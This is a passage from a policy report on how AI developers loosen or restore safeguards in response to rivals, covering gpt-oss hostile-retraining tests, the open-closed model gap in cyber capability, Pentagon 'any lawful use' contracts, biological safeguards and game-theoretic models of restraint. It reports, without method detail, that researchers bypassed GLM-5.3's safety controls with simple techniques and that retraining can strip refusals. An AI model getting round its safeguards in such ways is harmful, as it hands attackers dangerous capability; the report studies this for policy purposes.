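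OpenAI compared the results with those of its own closed model, o3, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get by evading the model's safeguards.

| Area | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
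| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Generally the most capable, often by little |
| Biology, tests with the nonprofit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with browsing |
| Cybersecurity | No better on any test | Not compared |

The extra training helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. In the cybersecurity tests, the original model never refused, and browsing rarely helped. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The retrained model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

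OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI used these results in its release decision. OpenAI asked whether attackers could retrain the larger model to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that they couldn't. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, and found that on most evaluations, another open-weight model already scored the same as gpt-oss or close to it.

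The threshold in the first question doesn't depend on rivals, but the baseline in the second changes as they release new models. Wallace and colleagues explain that they relied more on the comparison with existing models than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little after publishing a model's weights. So rivals' open models influenced the decision, and OpenAI acknowledged this.

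OpenAI was reassured by a comparison that used gpt-oss as released. An attacker would want the retrained version, which was generally the strongest open model in the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues hadn't retrained the competing models in the same way, so they probably underestimated those models, and the retrained gpt-oss's lead may have been smaller than it looked. The researchers conclude that the release may contribute a small amount of new biological capability. They also acknowledge that their training data was limited, many scores were noisy, and they didn't measure how easy each model was to retrain.

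OpenAI didn't lower a required safeguard when it released gpt-oss. The model stayed below High capability even after hostile retraining, so the framework didn't require the protections that High triggers, and OpenAI didn't need its competitor clause. OpenAI gave up the monitoring and access control it keeps for hosted models, but it had good reason to think gpt-oss couldn't do severe harm. The comparison with rivals informed the release. It would have mattered far more if the retrained model had reached High, because OpenAI would then have had to decide whether the availability of other open models justified publishing it.

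Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could raise capability to High or Critical without any single large step, and they urge developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Once OpenAI released gpt-oss, it became part of the baseline for judging the marginal risk of later releases.

### How far behind open models are in late 2026

Open models have since become far more capable, but they still trail the best closed ones. The size of the gap depends on what researchers measure and the start date they use.

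Raschka found that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a general-ability score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap tends to be wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

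Two government institutes had tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found it comparable to closed models from four months earlier. In AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise found its hacking ability similar to that of a closed model from February.

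| Source | Ability | Open model | Behind closed models by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |

AISI had found that open models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed models in cybersecurity by 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed by the summer of 2026. It may have stopped narrowing since. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks and that the gap has broadly held.

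Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and that lag has grown to 93 days only because a month has passed. Defenders can use the lag at launch to see how long they had, and the current lag to see how old the freely available capability is. Public benchmarks may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Raschka notes that closed developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

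The gap between open and closed models limits how far a company can use open weights to justify relaxing its safeguards. If the best open model equals the company's model from three months ago, the argument covers at most that model and older ones. Attackers can't download anything as good as the company's newest model, so relaxing filters across all its products would give them capabilities that no open release had provided.

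### What the gap is worth to defenders

A safeguard that attackers can avoid in six months may still be worth having, because defenders can use that time to find vulnerabilities. When Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could construct sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, it limited access to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Anthropic announced its model, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had made similar abilities available to anyone.

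An invented example shows how much the length of the window matters. Suppose critical software contains 1,200 serious flaws, and defenders with early access fix 150 a month. If a comparable open model appears after seven months, 150 flaws will remain. If it appears after four months, 600 will remain, four times as many.

Defenders have less time than the gap between models suggests, because users also have to install the fixes. If that takes two months, 450 flaws are still open to attack when the open model arrives after seven months, and 900 if it arrives after four. Attackers can study a published fix to learn what was wrong. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

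Some commentators conclude that safeguards on closed models aren't worth the effort. A Lawfare article argues that governments should prepare for everyone being able to run a model like Mythos on a desktop computer, and should focus less on mandating guardrails and more on improving cybersecurity. The advice to improve cybersecurity is sound, but guardrails complement that work, since putting them on each new generation of closed models gives defenders more time to do it.

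Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, and gave selected security partners early access. In the example above, two weeks allow 75 more fixes. The safety controls seem to have helped less than the delay. Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Anthropic's own protected models. They work for a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI had similarly found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of other recent open models.

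GLM-5.3 was much more likely than R1 to cause a baseline reset, because it combined a dangerous ability with weak safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic did not visibly loosen their own safeguards in response. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, both still required organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with such skills.

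An earlier episode is weak evidence for the opposite. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reported on 23 June that OpenAI had just made its model GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive, a week after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. No public statement connects the two, and a week is little time to make such a decision. The same update also put OpenAI's model ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on important benchmarks, so competition with Anthropic explains the change at least as well.

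### Weighing the case for open weights

Open weights have large benefits that hosted products can't fully replace. AISI, which worries about the risks, says that some of its own safety research requires access to weights. Hospitals and banks can keep sensitive data on their own machines and depend on a model that nobody else can change or discontinue. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants on a phone with no signal. Open models also keep a few companies from controlling the technology, and they let defenders adapt a model to their own systems without permission.

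Open-weight models are often cheaper, for attackers as well as for other users. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

Many of these benefits don't require a model near the frontier. A model small enough to run on a farmer's phone lacks the hacking ability of GLM-5.3, and a rule that applied only to the most dangerous releases would not cover it. The difficult cases are those where the benefit and the danger come from the same ability, as when a hospital's security team wants the best vulnerability finder it can run privately. In October 2026, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, even Lambert, a supporter of open models, reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), though he thought the rush of people and money into fixing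 software looked like the system working.

In November 2026 the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai proposed a way of handling such cases in the framework by Tse and colleagues. It covers only open models that approach or match the frontier in a dangerous area. Developers would assess what a well-resourced attacker could extract by retraining the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and would set capability thresholds lower than for a closed model because they can't add protections later. They would then place the model in one of three zones:

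- Green: publish the weights, provided that the risk remains broadly acceptable even after hostile modification.
- Yellow: restrict or stage the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access first or hosting the model while testing continues.
- Red: suspend the release.

Tse and colleagues also recommend filtering dangerous material out of the training data, since users can't easily recover knowledge a model never acquired. This appears to be one of the most durable protections for open weights, but the filtering has to be thorough. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology-related data used to train gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that this had no substantial effect on the model's abilities.

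Tse and colleagues' proposal could reintroduce the problem of moving baselines, because it would base scrutiny on a model's position relative to the closed frontier. Models beyond the frontier would get the most intensive evaluation and outside audits, while those well below it would need only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry. As closed models improve, an open model with GLM-5.3's abilities would move from the strict tier to the light one without becoming any less useful to an attacker. The red zone should prevent the worst outcomes, because it depends on fixed limits for each type of danger. Below those limits, much would depend on another of their recommendations, that developers periodically check whether many small increases have together changed what is safe to release.

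## Cases in which rivals followed a looser or stricter policy

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can copy a rival's looser policy and abandon it a month later, whereas nobody can take back open weights. Only a handful of episodes suggest that developers running their own models have followed one another, and the evidence for most of them is thin. The best evidence is a developer's own statement that a rival influenced it. Insider reports and internal documents come next, and timing alone is weak evidence.

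### DALL-E 2 after Stable Diffusion

In March 2022 OpenAI gave 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users access to DALL-E 2, a model that turns written descriptions into images. On 22 August the start-up Stability AI released a competing model, Stable Diffusion, that anyone could download. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told KQED that the model had "zero guardrails" and that getting a copy running had taken about an hour. On 28 September OpenAI removed the waiting list for DALL-E.

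The order of events is consistent with OpenAI resetting its standards in response to Stable Diffusion. The kind of change fits loosely, since OpenAI removed a waiting list, which limits access, and Stable Diffusion had no such limit. But OpenAI didn't mention a rival. In *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), it said that months of real use had helped it improve its safety systems, including filters that were better at rejecting sexual and violent requests and new ways to detect misuse.

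OpenAI had also been widening access since the spring. By its own timeline, it was adding 1,000 users a week in April and opened a paid beta in June to more than a million people. By late September, 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day. Most of the expansion was therefore under way before Stability AI released anything, and only the timing suggests a reset. OpenAI may have worried about losing users to a free alternative, but it would probably have dropped the waiting list within a few months anyway.

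Google and Meta didn't follow by releasing their own image models to the public. According to Automation Alley, both companies revealed their systems soon after DALL-E appeared but said the systems weren't ready for the public, even as start-ups released theirs.

### Google after ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already had a chatbot that could rival it, LaMDA, but had offered it to only a small number of people. The New York Times reported in January 2023, in an article reprinted by Deccan Herald, that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had declared a "code red". A panel of executives met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut to review upcoming products, and Google planned to unveil more than 20 in 2023. The newspaper had seen a slide presentation and spoken to people who knew of the company's plans.

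In the slides, Google also made accuracy and safety priorities for a version of its search engine with chatbot features. It set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb hateful, dangerous or misleading output rather than prevent it. The New York Times reported that Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it took when releasing AI, and would use a fast track called the "Green Lane" to push the employees who check products for fairness and ethics to approve them more quickly. According to Fast Company Middle East, Google then hurried to announce its own chatbot, Bard. It did so on 6 February 2023, just under ten weeks after ChatGPT's release.

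Commercial pressure was surely the main reason Google hurried, since ChatGPT was an exciting product that threatened a $149 billion search business. A sceptic could compare this with Boeing's response to the A320neo and argue that Google would have hurried even if OpenAI had been extremely careful. But Boeing had no comparable aircraft ready, whereas Google was holding back a comparable chatbot. Companies had been cautious about releasing language models because the models tended to make false and biased statements. After OpenAI released one with those flaws and the public loved it, Google became willing to take more of the same risk, as happens in a baseline reset.

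This is the best-documented case of a developer following a rival's looser practice. Google didn't write the slides for the public, and publicly it said only that it continued to test its technology to make sure it was helpful and safe. But the slides describe plans, and it isn't clear which checks Google went on to shorten or skip.

Altman responded on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". He promised that OpenAI would accept less and less risk from new models as they became more powerful.

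### Military use, 2024 and 2025

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that OpenAI had removed the general military ban during a larger rewrite. OpenAI kept a rule against using its products to harm people, which gave weapons as an example. A spokesperson first said the aim was a clearer set of principles, and later added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Fortune (2024), news emerged a week after the change that OpenAI was working on software projects for the Pentagon.

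There is no good reason to count OpenAI's decision to drop its ban as a reset. OpenAI named no rival, no competing AI laboratory is known to have dropped a similar ban first, and the prospect of a very large customer is enough to explain the decision. But OpenAI may have set an example for others.

Google may have followed OpenAI in loosening its policy. In 2018 it pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025, nearly 13 months after OpenAI's change. In *Responsible AI*, Google pointed to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead in AI.

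In a sentence that resembles risk accounting, Google's announcement said the company would consider whether a project needed specially developed technology or relied on "general purpose, widely-available technology". A company that reasons this way can treat a military project as less troubling if other suppliers already sell the same capability. As more of its rivals sell AI to armed forces, more projects would seem acceptable.

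Even so, the link to OpenAI is weak. Competition between democracies and other countries presumably means competition with China. Google was also returning to defence work well before OpenAI changed its policy, having won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022, according to The Next Web. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) points to another possible influence, President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier, which Pichai attended.

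### The Pentagon's contract terms

In 2026 the Pentagon asked several developers to accept the same looser terms, which meant it could use one developer's acceptance to press the others. It had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes them as agreements to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

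By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only one of the four companies' models on the military's classified networks. Anthropic prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The other three companies supplied models for unclassified systems, and Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that all three had agreed to lift, for the military, the guardrails that apply to ordinary users.

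A Pentagon strategy published in January 2026 required all AI service contracts to include "any lawful use" wording within 180 days, according to Defense One (2026). A supplier that accepts this wording without exceptions can no longer forbid a use that the law allows. The four companies responded at different times and in different ways.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Response |
|---|---|---|
| By mid-February | xAI | Accepts "all lawful use" at any classification level |
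| 26 February | Anthropic | Refuses to give up its two prohibitions |
| 27 February | OpenAI | Accepts "all lawful purposes", with technical controls and some contractual limits |
| 2 March | OpenAI | Announces added wording against domestic surveillance |
| 27 April | Google | Accepts "any lawful government purpose", with limits that experts consider unenforceable |

Accounts differ on the order in which the companies acted. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Pushes Back on Pentagon Pressure to Loosen AI Use Restrictions* reports that Google, OpenAI and xAI complied before Anthropic refused. But OpenAI said as late as 19 February that classified work would require a new or modified agreement, and Google signed its agreement for classified work in April. The table's dates are therefore more likely to be right for classified use, where the disputed limits matter most.

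#### How the Pentagon used one supplier against another

On 15 February a senior administration official told Axios that one of Anthropic's three competitors had agreed to the terms and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. Four days later, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) identified the company as xAI. An official was confident that OpenAI and Google would also agree, but people familiar with the talks thought this was much less certain. Axios also reported an admission that the public dispute was helping to shape the talks with Anthropic's competitors.

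The Pentagon gained leverage over Anthropic each time another supplier agreed, because it had one more possible replacement for Claude. An official had conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly and that competing models were "just behind" for specialised government work. By punishing Anthropic, the Pentagon also showed the remaining companies how much refusing could hurt them. If all four had refused, the Pentagon would have had no comparable American model to switch to, and its threat would have been far less credible.

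Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reconstructs the final days from a court opinion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept. (Anthropic released the version of its safety policy without the pause commitment the same day they met, but no public evidence connects the two events.) Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

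#### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February. According to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, it announced the agreement shortly after the Pentagon said it was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. OpenAI presented the agreement as stricter than Anthropic's. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. To help enforce these limits, it planned to run the models only in the cloud, behind safety systems it controlled, and to keep OpenAI staff with security clearances involved.

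The contract is looser on weapons than this list suggests. OpenAI's models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic's prohibition applied whether or not the law required human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes can't loosen the limit. That makes the limit a kind of fixed baseline, though one based on standards the government wrote.

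OpenAI said it signed because the military needed strong AI models and because it wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and American AI laboratories. It asked the government to offer every laboratory the same terms and opposed Anthropic's designation. It criticised unnamed laboratories that had reduced their guardrails and relied on usage policies instead, and it did not cite xAI as a model. After employees objected and some customers boycotted ChatGPT, Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and OpenAI added explicit wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from companies.

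Google signed two months later. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that it amended its existing contract. Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) describes wording under which Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't oblige the Pentagon to do anything. According to Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, Google must also remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful, which OpenAI's contract didn't appear to require. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, considered Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. OpenAI had published only part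 of its contract, so the comparison could change.

Google also came closest to citing its rivals. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), it said it was proud to join "a broad consortium of leading AI labs" and other technology companies supporting national security. Nolan points out that Google could now argue that it was not the only company to accept such terms, a defence it didn't have during Project Maven. A Google DeepMind researcher said the company's silence about the contract reflected a hope that people had moved on and that "this is the new normal".

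#### Whether these were resets

The Pentagon made the same demand of all four companies, which explains why the contracts contain such similar wording. The demand explains less well why Google accepted weaker terms than OpenAI had, despite an open letter from close to 600 employees. A similar protest had ended Google's work on Project Maven. Another explanation, from Nolan's sources, is that layoffs and restrictions on internal communication had weakened employees' influence. Most likely, the Pentagon's demand started the process and the earlier acceptances made it easier for Google to agree. The evidence that a rival influenced OpenAI is weaker. OpenAI signed at least 12 days after xAI had reportedly agreed, but it didn't adopt xAI's position, and the Pentagon was pressing it too.

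Critics and the Pentagon also disagree about whether these contracts loosened a safeguard. The Pentagon argues that the military should decide how to use a lawful tool. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court noted Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The majority held that it was up to the president and the defense secretary to balance the competing risks. On this view, a company that accepts "any lawful use" leaves the safeguard to elected officials. Critics find that inadequate because, as legal experts told Nolan, the government can lawfully buy commercial data about Americans and analyse it with AI, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance.

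Anthropic lost substantial Pentagon business by refusing. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Claude for classified work. A California judge had ruled in August that designating Anthropic a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but the ruling left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), and on 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.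 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely.

Future suppliers may face the same pressure whatever the court decides. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes a presidential memorandum that directs national security officials, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies.

### Biological safeguards in 2025

Stricter safeguards against biological misuse also spread between developers. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which combined stronger security for the model's weights with automated filters for dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On 17 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry and added automated monitoring, action against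 suspicious accounts, and payments to outsiders who found ways past its defences.

Google followed on 1 August. It reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had set off an early warning for this group of weapons, short of the capability threshold, and that it had added protections as a precaution. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July without a public safety report, which researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic openly criticised. On 20 August xAI published a report describing filters for biological and chemical weapons, along with its framework limiting how many restricted requests a model could answer.

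OpenAI raised concerns about biology before Anthropic acted in May 2025, which suggests that it was not imitating Anthropic. In February, in the safety documentation for its deep research tool, OpenAI warned that its models were on the verge of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross that threshold soon. In April it committed itself to safeguards at that level by publishing the framework that required them. This timing supports Bengio and colleagues' view that developers added safeguards in 2025 because of their own test results. Several companies were reaching the same capability within a few months of one another.

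Anthropic's example may still have affected how OpenAI handled uncertainty. Neither company had shown that its model crossed the threshold, and both added protections as a precaution. Only three months before ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had rated o3 below High. Once Anthropic had accepted the drawbacks of filters in a doubtful case, OpenAI would have found it awkward to insist on proof before doing the same. However, no statement or insider account confirms this, and ChatGPT agent's ability to use tools gave OpenAI a new reason for caution.

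Outside influence is more plausible in xAI's case, because the company published its safety report after rivals' employees had complained that there wasn't one. But EU rules may also explain the report. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August, and xAI had just agreed to sign the safety chapter of the code of practice. When xAI switched the filters on is also unclear, and it may have had them at launch but described them only later.

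### How strong the evidence is

The table lists OpenAI's removal of its ban on military use only as a possible first move, because OpenAI had no identifiable rival to follow.

| First mover | Follower | Delay | Follower's stated reason | Evidence that the first mover influenced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion | OpenAI ends the DALL-E waiting list | 5 weeks | Better safety systems | Inferred from timing; weak |
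| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Google accepts more risk | About 7 weeks until the first report | None given publicly | Reported by insiders and in internal slides; strong |
| OpenAI removes its military ban | Google removes its weapons and surveillance pledge | 13 months | Global competition; democracies should lead | Inferred from timing; weak |
| xAI accepts "all lawful use" | OpenAI signs a classified contract | 12 days or more | Military need; calming the dispute | Inferred from timing; weak |
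| xAI and OpenAI accept the Pentagon's terms | Google signs on weaker terms than OpenAI | 2 months after OpenAI | Supporting national security within a "consortium" of suppliers | Partly stated by Google; moderate |
| Anthropic adds biological safeguards | OpenAI adds similar ones | 8 weeks | Precaution after its own tests | Inferred from timing; weak |
| Anthropic adds biological safeguards | Google adds protections | 10 weeks | Precaution after its own tests | Inferred from timing; weak |
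| Anthropic and OpenAI add biological safeguards | xAI publishes its own | 13 weeks after Anthropic | Preventing misuse | Inferred from timing and public criticism; weak |

Some rivals did not loosen their safeguards when another developer did. In 2022, Google and Meta withheld their image models while start-ups released theirs, so only one of the three large developers with such a model widened access in the weeks after Stable Diffusion's release. After xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, two of the remaining three laboratories signed and Anthropic refused. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their registration requirements for hacking models after Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

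The Google case of 2023 shows that a leading developer can accept more risk because a rival has released something the developer was holding back. These cases don't show how often this happens, because they became known for looking like races. Suppose developers had loosened a policy 40 times since 2022, a rival had followed in 5 of those cases, and reporters had written about only those 5. A reader of the news would think rivals always follow, when the true rate was one in eight. To estimate the rate, a researcher would have to list initial policy changes without knowing what came next, then check how each rival responded, including those that did nothing.

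Secrecy could instead make the count too low. The strongest evidence in the table is public because someone showed a newspaper Google's slides. A company with fewer leaks could have made the same decision for the same reason, and outsiders would have seen only a new product.

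## Whether one company can restore a safeguard alone

A developer that loosened a safeguard because of a rival can usually restore it without asking anyone, but it then bears the full burden while its rivals carry on as before. This is unilateral restoration, in which one developer puts a safeguard back without any assurance that the others will do the same. Whether the restoration lasts depends on what the company gains from its own safeguard, what it gains from everyone else's, and what it loses by being the only one to have it.

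### Prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models. In both, Cedar and Elm, the invented developers that ended up without filters, each earn 1 while neither has a filter. If both restored their filters, each would earn 3, because customers and regulators would have fewer attacks to blame on them. A company that restored its filter alone would earn 0, because it would annoy legitimate customers while attackers switched to the other company's AI. The two models differ only in what a company earns when it alone has no filter.

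| Cedar's earnings | Elm has a filter | Elm has no filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Cedar has a filter** | 3 | 0 |
| **Cedar has no filter** | 4 in a prisoner's dilemma, 2 in an assurance game | 1 |

If a company without a filter earns 4 when its rival has one, the two companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Cedar earns more without a filter whatever Elm does: 4 instead of 3 if Elm has one, and 1 instead of 0 if Elm doesn't. Elm faces the same figures, so both go without filters and earn 1, although both would prefer 3. Even a promise to restore the filters together wouldn't hold, because each company would gain by breaking it.

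If the company without a filter earns only 2, the companies are in an assurance game, or stag hunt, which Krueger thought might describe developers facing a very high risk of catastrophe. Cedar now wants a filter if Elm has one, and no filter if Elm has none, so the companies could settle into both having filters or neither having one. They can move from no filters to two without a penalty for cheating if each is confident enough that the other will add one too.

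In both games, Cedar's earnings fall from 1 to 0 if it restores its filter alone. But in the assurance game, Elm can then raise its own earnings from 2 to 3 by following, which also ends Cedar's loss. In the prisoner's dilemma, Elm is earning 4 and has no reason to follow. So a company thinking of going first needs some idea of how much its rival profits from being less careful than it is. It also has to make its safeguard visible, or the rival won't know there is anything to follow.

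### The smallest group for which restraint pays

In a larger industry, a company can gain from restraint even if some rivals never join. The economist Thomas Schelling extended these games to many players in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), starting with professional ice hockey players who went without helmets. One told Newsweek in 1969 that this was foolish, but that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". Some players feared a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. After a hockey stick badly injured Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, another player, Don Awrey, announced that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling writes that television viewers in Boston knew he didn't.

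Schelling used *k* for the size of the smallest group whose members would be better off if they all held back, even while everyone else carried on. In a prisoner's dilemma, the members of such a group are better off than before, but each would do better still by leaving, so the group needs an enforceable contract or some other form of discipline. In an assurance game, once a large enough group holds back, restraint becomes the best choice for everyone else too. Until that many people switch, Schelling warned, everyone can stay trapped, each waiting for the others.

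The more damage outsiders can do, the larger the cooperating group must be. In Schelling's example of a whaling fleet, if enough ships hunt without limit, the rest gain nothing by holding back, however many they are. But if the whalers want a lighthouse, they only need enough members to share the cost, even if many other ships use it for free.

AI safeguards include both kinds. A filter against attackers who can easily switch to another model is like the whaling limit, because a single well-known model without a filter can undo much of the benefit. Research on detecting deceptive behaviour in models is more like the lighthouse, because the laboratories that pay for it can use the results on their own models even if other laboratories contribute nothing.

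Schelling also noticed that a rule can change the drawbacks of a safeguard. Nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing a batting helmet that the league requires. Similarly, customers may think a company is fussy if it alone has a strict filter, but barely notice the filter if every product has it.

### Restraint in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. The team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e*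 is how much the team minds losing to that rival.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium safety level in the model is *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams. At that level, no team gains by changing its safety alone. Suppose μ is 2 and each team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster, so *e* is 1. Two teams would choose complete safety, but five would choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. If those five minded a rival's success half as much, they would choose 0.8, and the risk would fall to 20 percent.

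Suppose, under the same assumptions, that one of the five teams returns to complete safety while the others stay at 0.4. It wins only if it is more capable than each of the other four by at least 0.6, so its chance of winning drops from 20 percent to about 3.4 percent. The chance of disaster falls only from 60 percent to 58 percent, because one of the careless teams almost always wins instead. If all five returned to complete safety together, each would still have a 20 percent chance of winning, and there would be no risk of disaster.

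Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make the race more dangerous. In the five-team example, the risk rises from 60 to about 67 percent when each team learns its own capability, and stays there when all the capabilities are public. This information is about capability, while companies in the assurance game need to see what others are doing, so the two findings are compatible. Cedar needs to know that Elm has restored its filter, but not how close Elm is to a breakthrough.

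The race model is bleak partly because it assumes there is only one prize and no second chance to win it. Real developers sell competing products at the same time, release new ones every few months and learn from their mistakes. A company that falls a month behind may catch up with its next release, so it should usually lose less through restraint than the race model implies.

### When one developer misjudges the danger

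Developers can also undermine a standard without wanting to race. Suppose five developers want what is best for the world, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a safeguard is unnecessary. The chance that at least one drops it is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many actors can take a step alone, the most permissive actor tends to decide for all.

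Restoring a safeguard can be harder for the same reason. If all five companies must act, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of deciding that restoration is worthwhile, the chance that all five do is only 33 percent. One company's mistake can undo a standard that all five must agree to restore, though this depends on how costly the safeguard is.

### An example with five developers

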